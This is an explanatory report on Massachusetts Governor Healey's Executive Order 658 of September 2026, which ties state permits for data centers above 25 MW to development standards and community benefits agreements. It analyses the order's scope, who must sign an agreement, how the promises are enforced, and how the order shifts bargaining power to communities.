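# Massachusetts Executive Order 658: Local Consent for Data Centers

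## Data centers in Massachusetts and the permits they need

On September 8, 2026, Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey signed Executive Order No. 658. It directs state agencies to withhold permits from large data centers unless the developer meets the state's development standards and has a community benefits agreement. In this binding contract, the developer promises the host city or town money, services or limits on harm. "Unless a community says yes to a data center, we're saying no," Healey said that afternoon, according to the Greenfield Recorder.

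The order took effect when it was signed, according to *Governor Healey Issues Executive Order Establishing New Requirements for Data Centers*, a summary by the law firm Pierce Atwood. Whether the order covers a new or expanded data center depends mainly on whether the facility's peak demand exceeds 25 megawatts (MW). Peak demand is the most electric power a facility draws at any one time.

### What a data center is

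A data center is a building, often very large, that houses the servers, storage and network equipment companies use to hold and process data. Anyone who opens a website or checks email is connecting to one (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2026). Some companies run data centers for their own use. Others run colocation sites, where many tenants rent space for their equipment.

The servers run day and night and give off a lot of heat, so a data center needs power for cooling as well as computing, and often water too. *Data centers in Massachusetts*, a page by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, distinguishes "power capacity", which is all the electricity a campus can draw from the grid, from "IT capacity", which is the part that reaches the servers and chips. Most operators also keep diesel generators on site in case the grid fails. These generators matter a good deal to the permit system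 because they burn fuel near people's homes.

Cloud computing and artificial intelligence have driven up demand for data centers across the country, as WBUR's *Opposition to data centers grows in Mass. cities and towns* (2026) describes. AI has also made new data centers bigger, because training a large AI model, or running one for millions of users, takes thousands of chips that use a lot of power, and developers prefer to put them close together. The industry calls its largest data centers "hyperscale". An interview in the Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers* (2026) gives the standard definition as more than 10,000 square feet and more than 5,000 servers, and adds that new projects are far larger. Cleanview instead defines the term by customer, as a campus for one of the largest cloud and AI companies, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, usually drawing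 hundreds of megawatts. It is less certain how long the growth will last. The Rockefeller Institute of Government cites estimates that generative AI is growing by 40 percent a year, but also economists and investors who suspect a speculative bubble.

A 300-unit apartment building typically uses 1 MW, according to a presentation by Josh Ryor, the state's assistant secretary of energy. CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news site, obtained the presentation through a public records request. By that measure, a 25 MW data center uses as much power as 7,500 apartments. The largest project now before a Massachusetts town, a 900 MW campus in Sutton, would use as much as 270,000 apartments.

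### A small market with high prices

Nobody has an official count of the data centers in Massachusetts, and published figures range from 8 to 58. Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor, wrote in January 2026 that the state had 39, compared with 665 in Virginia. Boston 25 News reported about 50 on the day of the signing. CommonWealth Beacon reported 55 in March, citing Baxtel, a data center research company. Baxtel's *Massachusetts Data Center Market* listed 58 in November. That same month, Cleanview counted only 8 in operation and 3 in planning.

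The highest and lowest figures differ mostly because the sources count different things. Cleanview counts whole buildings and concentrates on large ones. Directories often count facilities, and a facility may be a single room, so ten tenants' rooms in one building can appear as ten data centers. Cleanview's figure is probably too low for this report, since its list of operating sites omits the Lowell center that caused the state's best-known dispute. Minogue gave no method for the figure of 39. The differences among 50, 55 and 58 are small enough that rounding and updates could explain them.

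The Massachusetts data center market is very small when measured by power, which is a better measure than the number of sites. The 58 facilities that Baxtel lists have a total of 170 MW, an average of about 3 MW each, and the total has not grown since 2022. The largest operator, Markley Group, has 40 MW across two sites, in Boston and Lowell. The next largest, Digital Realty, has 22 MW across four. If those figures are right, at most one data center now running in Massachusetts exceeds the order's 25 MW threshold, and it would have to be one of Markley's. CommonWealth Beacon reported in March that none of the existing centers was a hyperscaler.

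The main reason is cost. Data centers cluster where land is cheap and where electricity, water and fast fiber-optic connections are easy to get, according to the Warrington College of Business at the University of Florida, and tax breaks have also influenced where they locate. Klein (2026) wrote in *Bracing for the data center boom* that Massachusetts has some of the highest electricity and land prices in the country, and cited federal figures of 24 cents per kilowatt-hour for commercial electricity in the state, compared with a national average of 15 cents. If a 25 MW center ran at full load all year, it would use 219 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $53 million at the Massachusetts rate and $33 million at the national average. The true gap could differ, because a buyer of that size may well get a better price than the average business.

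Land is the other obstacle, especially in the older cities. In The New Bedford Light's *Data centers subjected to local approvals under Healey order*, Derek Santos, who directs the New Bedford Economic Development Council, says that even a 95-acre site in the city is only a third of the land a new data center needs. Western Massachusetts is a partial exception to these obstacles. It has large open tracts, and *Exercise Caution with Data Centers*, an editorial in the regional business journal BusinessWest, notes that Westfield and Holyoke also have comparatively cheap power. A developer proposed a $4 billion campus in Westfield five years ago, largely for those reasons.

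High prices have so far held off the largest projects. At the signing, Healey said the state wants to use the order to act before developers' interest picks up, according to *Massachusetts Will Require New Data Centers to Use Clean Energy* (Ryan and Chediak, 2026). Officials' expectations of demand vary a lot. The regional grid operator projects about 400 MW of new data center demand in all of New England by 2040, while Ryor warned in slides that data centers could raise peak demand in Massachusetts alone by 25 percent.

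The lower forecast already looks doubtful. In November 2026 the Kraft Group and one of its companies proposed the Sutton campus. According to Baxtel, it would have ten buildings, cost more than $16 billion and need roughly 900 MW at full build-out. That is more than twice the grid operator's figure for the region and over five times what all the data centers in the state use today. The campus is still only a proposal. The town has promised to consider it in good faith (CBS News, *Mega data center proposed by Kraft Group getting "good-faith consideration"*), and residents have come out against it (Savage, 2026, *‘I will leave’*).

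### Who approves a data center

A data center developer in Massachusetts needs several local and state approvals, which vary with the site and design. The best short list of them is in the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Healey-Driscoll Administration Statement of Expectations for Responsible Data Center Development and Operations* (the Framework), a policy document that Healey issued on June 25, 2026. The Framework supplements but does not replace these requirements.

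Every project starts with the city or town, whose zoning decides what an owner may build on a piece of land. Local building, traffic and noise rules also apply. If zoning requires a special permit, a local board weighs the particular project and may turn it down. Officials have little power to refuse a use that zoning allows "by right", even if neighbors object, because they only check the plans against the written rules. Many communities wrote their zoning without data centers in mind. In New Bedford, Mayor Jon Mitchell told the city council in September that existing zoning allowed data centers by right in certain areas, and he asked for a ban. Other places have passed a moratorium, a temporary halt on new projects, while they rewrite their rules.

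Of the state agencies, a data center is most likely to deal with the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection (MassDEP), which issues air, water and waste permits. This is usually because of the center's backup power. In Lowell, MassDEP approved an air quality plan under which Markley would add eight generators and run 27 diesel generators in all. A data center that pumps its own cooling water may also need a permit under the Water Management Act, which governs large withdrawals from rivers and wells, while one that buys from the town supply may not.

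Two further state reviews apply only to some projects. The Massachusetts Environmental Policy Act (MEPA) requires the developer to study a project's environmental effects and disclose the harm. The Framework lists MEPA review "where applicable", and it generally covers projects that need a state permit, money or land and pass certain size thresholds. The review is not itself a permit, so the permitting agencies make their own decisions afterward. The Energy Facilities Siting Board (EFSB), which approves large energy facilities, gets involved when a developer wants to build more than 25 MW of generation on the site.

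The order's threshold is also 25 MW, but it refers to the power a project consumes, while the EFSB's refers to the power a project generates. A 100 MW data center that takes all its electricity from the grid is well over the order's threshold but has no power plant for the EFSB to approve. A data center with enough diesel generators to back up a load of more than 25 MW would have more than 25 MW of generating equipment, and the Framework leaves open whether backup equipment counts toward the EFSB's threshold.

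| Approval | Who decides | Does a large data center need it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zoning, building, traffic and noise rules | City or town | Always, though a special permit only where zoning requires one |
| Air approval for backup generators | MassDEP | Usually, because most centers rely on diesel backup |
| Water withdrawal permit | MassDEP | Only if it takes large volumes from its own source |
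| MEPA review | State environmental secretary | Only if it needs state action and passes a size threshold |
| Approval of on-site generation | EFSB | Only if it builds more than 25 MW of generation |

A typical large project needs local approval and an air permit from MassDEP, and may need nothing else from the state. The order works by withholding state permits, so it affects only projects that need one, most often because of their diesel generators. The Framework urges developers to replace diesel with cleaner backup such as solar power and storage, and a developer who did so on a site with town water might need few state permits, if any. State permits also tend to come late, after a developer has found land and gauged local support. Boston 25 News reported that the five-year-old Westfield project had not yet sought any when Healey signed the order.

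### An AI industry and lower energy bills

Healey, a Democrat who was seeking a second term in the November 2026 election, had two aims in tension when she issued the order. One was to make Massachusetts a center of the AI industry. Biotechnology, long a strength of the state's economy, has stalled, and CommonWealth Beacon describes AI as a pillar of her economic plans. In 2024 she launched the Massachusetts AI Hub, a state program to promote the industry, with $100 million from that year's economic development law. She has since announced an "AI assistant" for all state workers and a partnership with Google that offers residents free AI training. "We need data centers," she said after launching the Google partnership in February 2026.

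Her other aim is to hold down energy bills, which are a major worry for voters and which Minogue made a campaign issue. In March she signed the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Executive Order No. 654* (2026), which set out to lower residents' bills by rapidly adding to the state's energy supply. In a June radio interview quoted in GBH's *Healey slams brakes on data center tax incentives* (2026), she gave two rules for data centers: "you can't suck energy off the grid and hurt other ratepayers" (people who pay utility bills), and you can't harm the environment, above all water. The state is also legally committed to halving its greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2030. It is already struggling to meet that target, and data centers running on gas would make it harder.

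The preamble to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Executive Order No. 658* states that residents should not bear the costs of data centers and should share in the jobs and local tax revenue. One expert told Adame (2026), in *AI experts say Healey’s order restricting data center construction in Mass*, that it was too early to tell whether the order would hurt the AI Hub. The conflict between the order and the Hub may be milder than it looks. A Boston company that builds AI tools for hospitals can rent computing from a data center in another state, and many companies do something similar. Nearby centers do reduce latency, the delay while data travels, and the Framework lists biotechnology, finance and defense among the industries that would benefit, but it is not obvious that the Hub needs a 900 MW campus in Worcester County.

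Asked at the signing why she had not sought a statewide moratorium, as lawmakers in fifteen states were considering, Healey answered that what mattered was to have rules in place. Her administration reached those rules over about two years:

- **November 2024.** Healey signs the economic development law. Besides the money for the AI Hub, it creates a sales and use tax exemption for qualified data centers, covering equipment, software, electricity and construction costs, as Morgan Lewis' *Qualified data center purchases now eligible for Massachusetts sales and use tax* (2025) sets out.
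- **August 2025.** The state proposes rules for the exemption in the Executive Office of Economic Development's *Notice of Public Hearing and Comment Period for Proposed New Regulation* (2025). Advocates press for stronger environmental protections, according to GBH's *Tax change lifts plans for hyperscale data center campus in Westfield* (2025).
- **Early 2026.** Lowell's city council votes 10–0 for a one-year moratorium on new data center construction, the first in the state.
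- **March 16, 2026.** Healey signs Executive Order No. 654 on energy supply and bills.
- **May 2026.** The tax exemption opens to applicants.
- **June 25, 2026.** Healey stops accepting applications for it and issues the Framework, both of which she announces in the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Governor Healey Halts Data Center Tax Incentive and Calls for Strict Guardrails* (2026).
- **September 8, 2026.** Healey signs Executive Order No. 658. Until then the Framework had been guidance for most developers. GBH's *Data centers will be subjected to local approvals under Healey order* (2026) reported that projects above 25 MW would now have to show that they follow it to get their permits.

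## Executive Order 658 and its condition on state permits

To get state permits for a Massachusetts data center covered by the order, a developer has to follow the Framework and sign a community benefits agreement. Healey has presented this as a local right to refuse, but the order's terms are less definite, mainly because they don't specify who else has to sign the agreement.

### Which projects the order covers

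The order applies only to centers that developers build or expand after September 8, 2026. For a new center, the test is whether peak demand exceeds 25 MW. For an expansion, according to Pierce Atwood, the test is whether the work adds more than 25 MW. Three examples show how this works:

- **A new 20 MW center.** The order does not cover it. The developer needs the usual local and state approvals but no community benefits agreement.
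- **A new 60 MW center.** The order covers it, and the developer must meet both conditions before getting a permit from the agencies that the order binds.
- **An expansion that adds 20 MW.** The order does not cover it, even if the center drew 20 MW before the work and draws 40 MW after it.

For an expansion, the more natural reading of the test is that only the added power counts. In Pierce Atwood's summary, the order applies to centers that either exceed 25 MW or, in the case of an expansion, add more than 25 MW. The first half could also be read to cover any expanded center whose total exceeds 25 MW, but then the second half would have no purpose, because a center that adds more than 25 MW always ends up above 25 MW in total.

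On that reading, a developer could open a 20 MW center, add 20 MW a few years later and another 20 MW after that, all without an agreement, while a competitor who built 60 MW at once would need one. Pierce Atwood mentions no rule for adding up phases. An agency might treat the phases as one project if the developer had announced them all at the start, but a company that decided on each phase separately would have a better case against needing an agreement.

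Splitting a project into separate buildings is less likely to work. The order takes its definition of a data center from the rules for the state's sales tax exemption. Those rules, the Massachusetts Executive Office of Economic Development's *Qualified Data Centers*, count "a building or series of buildings" as one data center, so three 20 MW buildings on one campus would probably count as a 60 MW center. Counting buildings separately would matter little in Sutton, where ten buildings sharing 900 MW would average 90 MW each.

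To qualify for the exemption, the tax rules also require a data center to have at least 100,000 square feet, $50 million of investment over ten years and 100 permanent jobs. These minimums don't apply to the order, because they define a "qualified" data center and the order uses the broader term. The order would therefore cover a compact 30 MW center with 40 employees, even though it would be too small for the tax break.

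Healey said at the signing that the order applies only to future projects. It therefore does not cover a center that is already running, such as Markley's in Lowell, unless the owner adds more than 25 MW. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, welcomed the new rules in *Healey Executive Order Strengthens Data Center Safeguards, but Gaps Remain* (2026) but called for action on the harm existing centers cause.

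It is less clear how the order applies to projects that developers had proposed but not built by September 8. GBH reported that pending data centers will need agreements, which is consistent with a test based on when construction happens. The Westfield campus, which had not sought state permits when Healey signed, would be covered if its developer went ahead. A developer who already held one state permit on that day and still needed another could argue that the order changed the rules midway. Pierce Atwood says it is unclear what the limit to future projects will mean in practice.

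Some large projects are exempt. *Massachusetts Establishes New Framework for Data Center Development*, by the law firm Mintz, lists "certain facilities associated with" accredited colleges and universities, medical care institutions, academic research and state-sponsored programs. Mintz calls these exemptions narrow, but their scope depends on what "associated with" means. A university that builds a 30 MW computing center for its own researchers easily qualifies. A commercial developer who builds 100 MW and leases a tenth of it to a hospital presumably does not, and many arrangements fall in between. The exemption for state-sponsored programs might also cover computing that the state sponsors through its AI Hub, in which case the state would have exempted some of its own AI projects from the conditions it sets for private companies.

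### The two conditions for a permit

Section 1 of the order contains the permit rule. The order's formal text, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Establishing Requirements for Responsible Data Center Development and Operations in Massachusetts* (2026), names MassDEP and the EFSB at the start of that section. The Massachusetts Municipal Association, whose members are the state's cities and towns, also lists the office that runs MEPA review. These agencies may not issue any permit or authorization for a covered project until the developer has met both conditions. (Whether a governor can bind agencies in this way is a separate legal question.)

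One condition is to show that the project conforms with the Framework, which calls on developers to pay the full cost of the clean energy and electrical equipment their centers need, choose sites with enough water and wastewater capacity, and keep air emissions low. It also calls on them to give communities a "meaningful role" in planning, The New Bedford Light reported.

These standards are hard to apply to a permit because Healey's administration did not write them for that purpose. The *Statement of Expectations for Responsible Data Center Development and Operations in Massachusetts* describes its aims as clarity for developers and guidance for the agencies and municipalities that evaluate projects. A MassDEP official can measure whether a generator exceeds an emissions limit, but it is much less clear how to measure a meaningful role. Section 2 of the order requires agencies to amend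 their regulations to match the Framework, "consistent with existing authorities", and new regulations could set numerical standards for some of the expectations. Until then, agencies will have to judge projects one at a time. Mintz adds that the order sets up an interagency process to coordinate those reviews, which may keep two agencies from reaching opposite conclusions about the same project.

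The other condition is that the developer must submit a community benefits agreement made with "key stakeholders". The agreement must follow the standards of the Office of Environmental Justice and Equity (OEJE), part of the state's energy and environment department, and OEJE alone decides whether it does. Before filing the agreement, the developer must consult OEJE to confirm that it has carried out "meaningful engagement" with the public, according to the Massachusetts Municipal Association.

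For the 60 MW center, the developer would meet residents and officials, check with OEJE that this outreach was adequate, and negotiate and sign an agreement. OEJE would review the agreement, and the permitting agencies would review the project against the Framework. Meeting both conditions would make a permit possible but not guarantee one, because MassDEP would still have to decide whether the backup generators met ordinary air pollution rules.

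Accounts differ on when the agreement is required. GBH and the Massachusetts Municipal Association reported that developers need one before state permitting can begin. Pierce Atwood wrote that agencies may not *issue* a permit without one, which would let MassDEP review an application while the developer was still negotiating. Pierce Atwood summarizes the order section by section, so its version is probably closer to the text.

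If the agreement had to come before every state process, including MEPA review, residents would have to bargain over limits on noise and exhaust before seeing the developer's environmental study. If it were due only before a permit, they could read the study first. Developers would also benefit from the later deadline, because they would know more about the cost of state requirements before promising money to the community.

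### Non-disclosure agreements

The order also bans non-disclosure agreements between state agencies and data center companies. A developer can no longer ask an agency to sign a promise to keep details such as the future tenant or expected power demand confidential. The governor's office said the ban would "ensure a transparent and fair approval process", GBH reported.

As GBH and the Massachusetts Municipal Association describe it, the ban covers only state agencies. A developer could still ask a mayor or a town's economic development director to sign such an agreement. Developers often talk to local officials first, so residents could still learn of a project months after their own government did. OEJE's review may discourage such secrecy, because its standards call for public engagement at the concept stage, before any application. A developer who had kept a project secret from residents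 would find it harder to show meaningful engagement.

### Deadlines and municipal guidance

Most of the order's other sections tell state agencies to write rules or give advice. Pierce Atwood lists these tasks:

| Section | Task | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Permitting agencies amend their regulations to match the Framework | None reported |
| 5 | MassDEP writes clean electricity rules and sets an alternative compliance payment, a fee for centers that fall short | December 31, 2026, for the payment |
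| 6 | The energy and environment department and MassDEP evaluate covered projects' greenhouse gas emissions | None reported |
| 7 | MassDEP writes rules to protect water quality and supply | None reported |
| 8 | The energy and environment department issues guidance on yearly disclosures by operating data centers | None reported |
| 9 | The energy and environment department, with the economic development department, publishes guidance for municipalities | December 31, 2026 |
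| 10 | State agencies answer questions from municipalities that are evaluating a project | Ongoing |
| 11 | State agencies encourage local hiring, apprenticeships and project labor agreements | Ongoing |
| 12 | The governor receives an annual report | From September 2027 |

The municipal guidance is likely to matter most to small towns, which may have one planner or none and no experience with data centers. It should help local officials, community groups and residents evaluate proposals and deal with developers. The Massachusetts Municipal Association reported that the two departments must consult municipalities, utilities, unions, businesses, environmental justice groups and the Attorney General's Office, among others, while writing it.

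As far as public reporting shows, the guidance had not appeared by early December 2026, a few weeks before it was due. Towns have been writing their own rules in the meantime, and on December 4 Klein described both towns and the Legislature as scrambling to draft rules. The wait is a practical problem for Sutton, which has a 900 MW proposal to consider now. The guidance would also be a convenient place for the state to explain who must sign a community benefits agreement.

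### Who has to sign the agreement

At the signing, Healey promised to refuse any data center "unless a community says yes". Most people would take that to mean a city council, a town meeting or the voters can stop a project. According to WAMC's *Mass. Gov. Healey issues orders regulating data center development*, her position is that a new data center will not get permits without the host community's support.

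Some of her other remarks that day were weaker. CBS News' *Gov. Healey signs executive order on new Massachusetts data centers* quotes her: "We're giving communities full voice." That is less than a veto, since officials can listen to residents and still approve a project. She also told reporters that a developer has to win community support, which "typically would come from a community benefits agreement". She was treating the agreement as evidence of consent, but how strong that evidence is depends on who signed it.

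Pierce Atwood's summary of Section 1 requires an agreement with "key stakeholders" and does not mention the city or town government. The term comes from OEJE's standards, the Massachusetts Office of Environmental Justice and Equity's *Standards and Guidelines for Community Benefit Plans and Community Benefit Agreements* (2026). There it covers a wide range of people and groups:

- residents, and the tenants, homeowners and businesses next to the site
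- public interest groups and community organizations
- mayors, town managers, council and select board members, and the heads of local planning, zoning and conservation boards
- regional planning officials
- tribal organizations

The standards let a coalition, local groups or the municipal government represent the community in an agreement. OEJE prefers that developers negotiate mainly with community coalitions, while local governments play a "supportive role" by hosting talks, giving legal advice and helping to enforce the agreement.

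The Massachusetts Municipal Association reads the order differently. It told its members that developers need an agreement "with the host community" and that the order halts state permitting for any center without local approval. GBH and The New Bedford Light also wrote of agreements with host communities. In this report, a host community is a city or town, but OEJE's standards use "community" for everyone who lives or works in the affected area as well as for their government. Healey's statement can therefore be true in OEJE's sense even if a city council has not given its approval.

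No public vote appears to be necessary either. Pierce Atwood mentions none, and OEJE's chapters on public engagement and negotiating agreements do not call for a city council or town meeting vote. If a municipality signs, its charter and bylaws determine who must approve the contract, and in some places that would mean a council vote. A coalition of private groups has no such rules. OEJE recommends public meetings, surveys and a published account of how residents' comments changed the project, but it sets no minimum level of support for a coalition.

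### What happens when a community disagrees

Suppose a city's mayor and council oppose the 60 MW center. The developer instead signs an agreement with a neighborhood association, a job-training charity and a group of local businesses. The developer could argue that all three are key stakeholders, that OEJE prefers coalitions to governments, and that Section 1 gives no single stakeholder a right to refuse.

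The city could reasonably reply that its elected officials are key stakeholders too, so an agreement that leaves them out is only with *some* key stakeholders. OEJE also wants coalitions to "reflect the interests and needs" of the people affected, and a developer who picked the three local groups most favorable to it might not meet that standard. The city could also cite Healey's promise, although she made it at a press conference and it is not part of the order.

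OEJE would have to settle the dispute. The state law that created it, *Office of environmental justice and equity*, puts an undersecretary in charge, whom the secretary of energy and environmental affairs appoints and can remove. The official who decides whether a community has agreed therefore works for the governor's administration. It would be politically awkward for Healey's administration to accept an agreement over a city's objection after what she said in September, but a later governor's appointees could do so without amending the order.

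Conversely, a city that needs tax revenue might sign the agreement while neighbors of the site object to the noise and diesel exhaust. Those neighbors are key stakeholders, but they have no clear power to block the agreement. They could complain to OEJE that the developer had not engaged with them properly, and OEJE would again decide.

Refusing to sign an agreement gives residents much more power over a large data center than over a clean energy project. OEJE wrote its March 2026 standards for clean energy projects such as power lines and battery sites, for which an agreement is optional. The state can approve those projects even if the community decides it does not want an agreement. The order makes the agreement compulsory for large data centers, so if the city, the neighbors and the local organizations all refuse, the developer has nothing to submit and the agencies must withhold its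 permits.

The order gives a community close to a veto if it is united against a project, but if the community is divided, OEJE holds the veto. This is still a significant change, since before September a developer could get an air permit without an agreement with anyone. But the order promises less than most people would take from Healey's statement, and opponents of a data center would be unwise to rely on it if a few local groups are willing to negotiate.

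### What the order adds to zoning

Where zoning requires a special permit, a local board could already reject a data center, so the order only adds a second obstacle. The order matters more where zoning allows data centers by right, as it did in parts of New Bedford in September.

If a developer had proposed the 60 MW center in one of those areas before the order, MassDEP would have judged its backup generators only on air pollution. Under the order, the developer also needs a community benefits agreement before MassDEP can issue the air permit. This requirement would give bargaining power to residents and officials who could not refuse the building itself.

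The order does not change the zoning. Pierce Atwood points out that a governor cannot amend state or municipal law by executive order. This limit also protects cities, because an agreement between a developer and a local coalition cannot override a zoning ban. The table shows how zoning and the agreement would combine for a covered project that needs a state permit.

| Local zoning | The city signs | The city refuses but other groups sign | Nobody signs |
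| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban or moratorium | Zoning stops the project until the city changes it or the moratorium ends | Zoning stops the project | Zoning stops the project |
| Special permit required | The local board and the state each decide | The local board can still refuse | No state permits |
| Allowed by right | The state decides | OEJE decides whether the agreement is enough | No state permits |

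A city that wants a dependable veto is therefore better off changing its zoning than relying on the order. A zoning ban needs no ruling from OEJE, and a city can apply it to a 20 MW center as easily as to a 60 MW one. By the time Healey signed the order, Holyoke and Shutesbury had banned data centers and Westfield had adopted a moratorium, the Greenfield Recorder reported. Easthampton, Northampton and Greenfield were considering moratoriums. The order is more useful to places that have not yet updated their zoning or that would accept a data center on the right terms.

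### Projects that need no state permit

The order does not affect a project that needs nothing from the agencies it binds. New York's Executive Order No. 62, under which the state's environmental agency pauses certain permits for data centers above 50 MW, has the same problem. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) that projects needing only local approvals may be unaffected, despite headlines about a statewide moratorium.

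In Massachusetts, such a project might be a 60 MW center that buys water from the town, uses batteries for backup power and stays below the size thresholds for MEPA review. MassDEP would have no air or water permit to withhold, so the developer could build without a community benefits agreement. The Conservation Law Foundation describes the order more accurately than Healey does on this point, as a condition on "key state permits".

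There are probably few projects like this today, because running a 60 MW center on batteries for a full day would take 1,440 megawatt-hours of storage, and diesel generators are the usual choice for long outages. But if a developer proposed one where zoning allowed data centers by right, the city would have little power to refuse it, and Section 1 would give the state none.

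## Community benefits agreements and the bargaining power they give

A developer with a covered project can't get a state permit until it has a community benefits agreement. Whoever can sign one with the developer can therefore ask for jobs, money or quieter equipment in return. How much they get depends on what each side would do if the talks failed.

### What goes into an agreement

The Massachusetts Office of Environmental Justice and Equity (OEJE) distinguishes a community benefits agreement from a community benefit plan. An agreement is a contract between the developer and the community, so the community can sue if the developer breaks it. A developer writes a plan after consulting residents, and nobody can enforce it in court. A plan can serve as a first draft of an agreement, but a developer who files only a plan has not met the order's condition.

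OEJE groups benefits into environmental justice, jobs and local business, infrastructure, and protection of health and the environment. Its examples for large energy facilities include:

- a guarantee that 30 to 50 percent of construction jobs go to people who live within a set distance
- solar panels and batteries for a library or community center
- better roads, storm drains or broadband
- air and water monitors that publish their readings in real time

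These are suggestions, and OEJE wants benefits in proportion to a project's size and impacts. The NAACP's *Community Benefits Agreement Template* sets a higher starting point for hiring, with local residents filling at least 40 to 50 percent of jobs. The developer would also pay prevailing wages (the standard local pay for a trade) and fund apprenticeships.

Hiring promises from a data center may be worth less than they sound, because most of the work ends with construction. If a finished center has 40 employees, a 50 percent local share comes to 20 jobs. A town might do better to ask for money or infrastructure. If it does want jobs, the agreement is the best place to get them, because the Framework expects job quality and training only from projects "receiving public incentives", according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' June announcement. Healey has stopped taking applications for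 the main incentive, the sales tax exemption.

OEJE recommends that each promise state who will benefit, who is responsible, what it will cost, when it is due and what happens if the developer misses the date. "We will support local youth" is too vague to meet that standard. "We will pay for ten apprenticeships a year at the regional technical school until 2037" comes much closer, and a court could tell whether the developer had kept the promise.

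### How benefits differ from mitigation

Mitigation means steps that avoid or reduce the harm a project does. OEJE holds that permits should require mitigation with or without a community benefits agreement, and that benefits should be additional. Suppose a data center's backup generators would be louder than its permit allows. Mufflers that bring them under the limit are mitigation, which the developer must install regardless of any agreement, while free air monitors for a nearby school are a benefit.

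A developer has an incentive to present the mufflers as a concession, because it can then get the town's signature in exchange for something it had to do anyway. A town without an experienced lawyer might not notice that the mufflers were already required.

The line is not always clear even in OEJE's own standards, which list noise-reducing design for facilities near homes as an example of a benefit. The Framework already directs developers to minimize noise and air emissions, and the order makes conformance with the Framework a permit condition. A sensible test is whether the state could issue the permit without the promise. Generators would count as a benefit only if they were quieter than the permit requires.

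*Senate No. 3213*, a bill in the Massachusetts Senate, would require data center developers to avoid environmental harm where they can, minimize what they can't avoid, and pay compensation for the rest. A separate clause would require a community benefits agreement under OEJE's guidelines, so a developer could not easily count one payment toward both requirements.

### The steps before and after filing

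OEJE sets out seven steps for working with a community:

1. **Identify who is affected.** The developer lists the affected communities and the groups in them, including residents, businesses, unions, health providers and tribes.
2. **Plan the engagement.** The plan covers goals, a timeline, translation, and resources such as stipends or childcare for people who take part.
3. **Hold the outreach.** The developer shares early project information and likely impacts, meets people at various times and places, and offers other ways to comment.
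4. **Record and respond.** The developer publishes what people said and shows how it affected the site, the design or the benefits.
5. **Write the commitments together.** If residents ask for one, the developer sets up an advisory committee to oversee them.
6. **Stay in touch.** Meetings continue through permitting, construction and operation.
7. **Report.** The developer tells the public what it did, what it heard and what it changed.

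The order adds a checkpoint to this sequence, the pre-filing consultation on "meaningful engagement" that the Massachusetts Municipal Association describes. OEJE defines the term as "early, continuous, accessible, and culturally competent public communication" that lets residents shape decisions. The consultation would naturally come after step 5, because the last two steps continue as long as the data center runs.

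The record from step 4 is probably the best evidence OEJE will have. A developer that moved its generators to the far side of the site after neighbors complained has a stronger case than one that held six meetings and changed nothing. The second developer might reply, however, that the complaints were about things it could not change.

It is hard to predict what OEJE will accept. It wrote the standards for energy projects that aren't required to have an agreement, so most of the steps are ones a developer "should" take. The standards set no minimum number of meetings, length of time or level of attendance. OEJE's first few decisions on data centers will matter a lot, because later developers will copy whatever it accepted.

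### Who enforces the promises

The people who signed an agreement have to enforce it. According to OEJE, the EFSB treats an agreement in an energy case as evidence of the project's benefits but neither approves nor enforces it. The order assigns OEJE to judge agreements for data centers, but none of the public summaries describes a state penalty for breaking one.

A community's bargaining power is greatest just before the state issues the permits, and much of it disappears afterward. If the developer stops paying for apprenticeships in year four, the community can no longer hold up the project and has to go to court. A city has a legal department to handle the case, but a coalition of neighborhood groups may have to raise money for a lawyer, and some of the groups may no longer exist by then.

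OEJE recommends writing remedies into the agreement, such as financial penalties or money held in escrow by a third party and released on agreed terms. Escrow is especially useful to a coalition because the developer hands over the money before any dispute starts. OEJE also suggests a conditional agreement, which takes effect only if the project wins final approval, so that the developer avoids paying for a data center it never gets to build.

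Promises about the distant future are the least certain. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) draws on interviews with officials, utility staff and advocates in several states. Several interviewees did not know of any data center that had shut down, so nobody can be sure whether a promise to clear the site once a data center closes will be kept.

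### A bargaining example

Before the order, a developer could largely ignore a town's objections where zoning allowed data centers by right. Now the developer could lose the whole project if the town refuses. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the difference.

Suppose a 60 MW data center would earn its developer $100 million over its lifetime, after all costs, and would do the town $20 million of harm through noise, traffic and lost land, after subtracting the property taxes it would pay. Suppose also that OEJE would accept only an agreement signed by the town. The town would refuse any offer below $20 million, and the developer wouldn't pay more than $100 million. Any figure in between leaves both better off. If they are equally good at bargaining, they might settle halfway, at $60 million, whereas without the order the developer could have paid nothing beyond property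 taxes.

The developer would pay much less if it had another site. If it could earn $70 million in New Hampshire, building in the town would be worth only $30 million more, so it would pay at most $30 million. The halfway point would fall to $25 million.

The town's finances also affect how little it would accept. Suppose the data center's taxes would let the town keep a school open, which residents value at a further $15 million. The town would then accept as little as $5 million.

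| Invented case | Least the town accepts | Most the developer pays | Halfway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No other site, town finances sound | $20 million | $100 million | $60 million |
| Developer has another site | $20 million | $30 million | $25 million |
| Town needs revenue | $5 million | $100 million | $52.5 million |
| Both | $5 million | $30 million | $17.5 million |

In the last case the payment is less than the $20 million of harm. The town as a whole still gains because it keeps the school, but the people who live beside the generators may well lose. A town that needs the money by the next budget could do worse than the table suggests, since halfway is a fair guess only when both sides can wait.

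Sometimes no deal is possible. If the New Hampshire site were worth $85 million, the developer would pay at most $15 million, and a town with sound finances would refuse. The developer would then build in New Hampshire, so the order would have worked as a veto.

Developers can often build elsewhere. At the commercial electricity prices that Klein cites, power for a 60 MW center running at full load would cost about $47 million a year more in Massachusetts than at the national average. A developer who still prefers Massachusetts probably has a reason, such as customers who need a center nearby, and a town can ask more of that developer than of one who could build anywhere.

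Communities also have to be willing to refuse a data center, and many in western Massachusetts clearly are. *Northampton data center moratorium* (Cammalleri, 2026) reports that Greenfield and Easthampton had joined Westfield in adopting moratoriums by early November. A city that badly wants a developer can end up offering it financial incentives instead. When Markley arrived in Lowell in 2015, the site, a former pasta factory, had been vacant for two decades. The city council unanimously approved tax breaks worth an estimated $77 million over 20 years (GBH, 2026).

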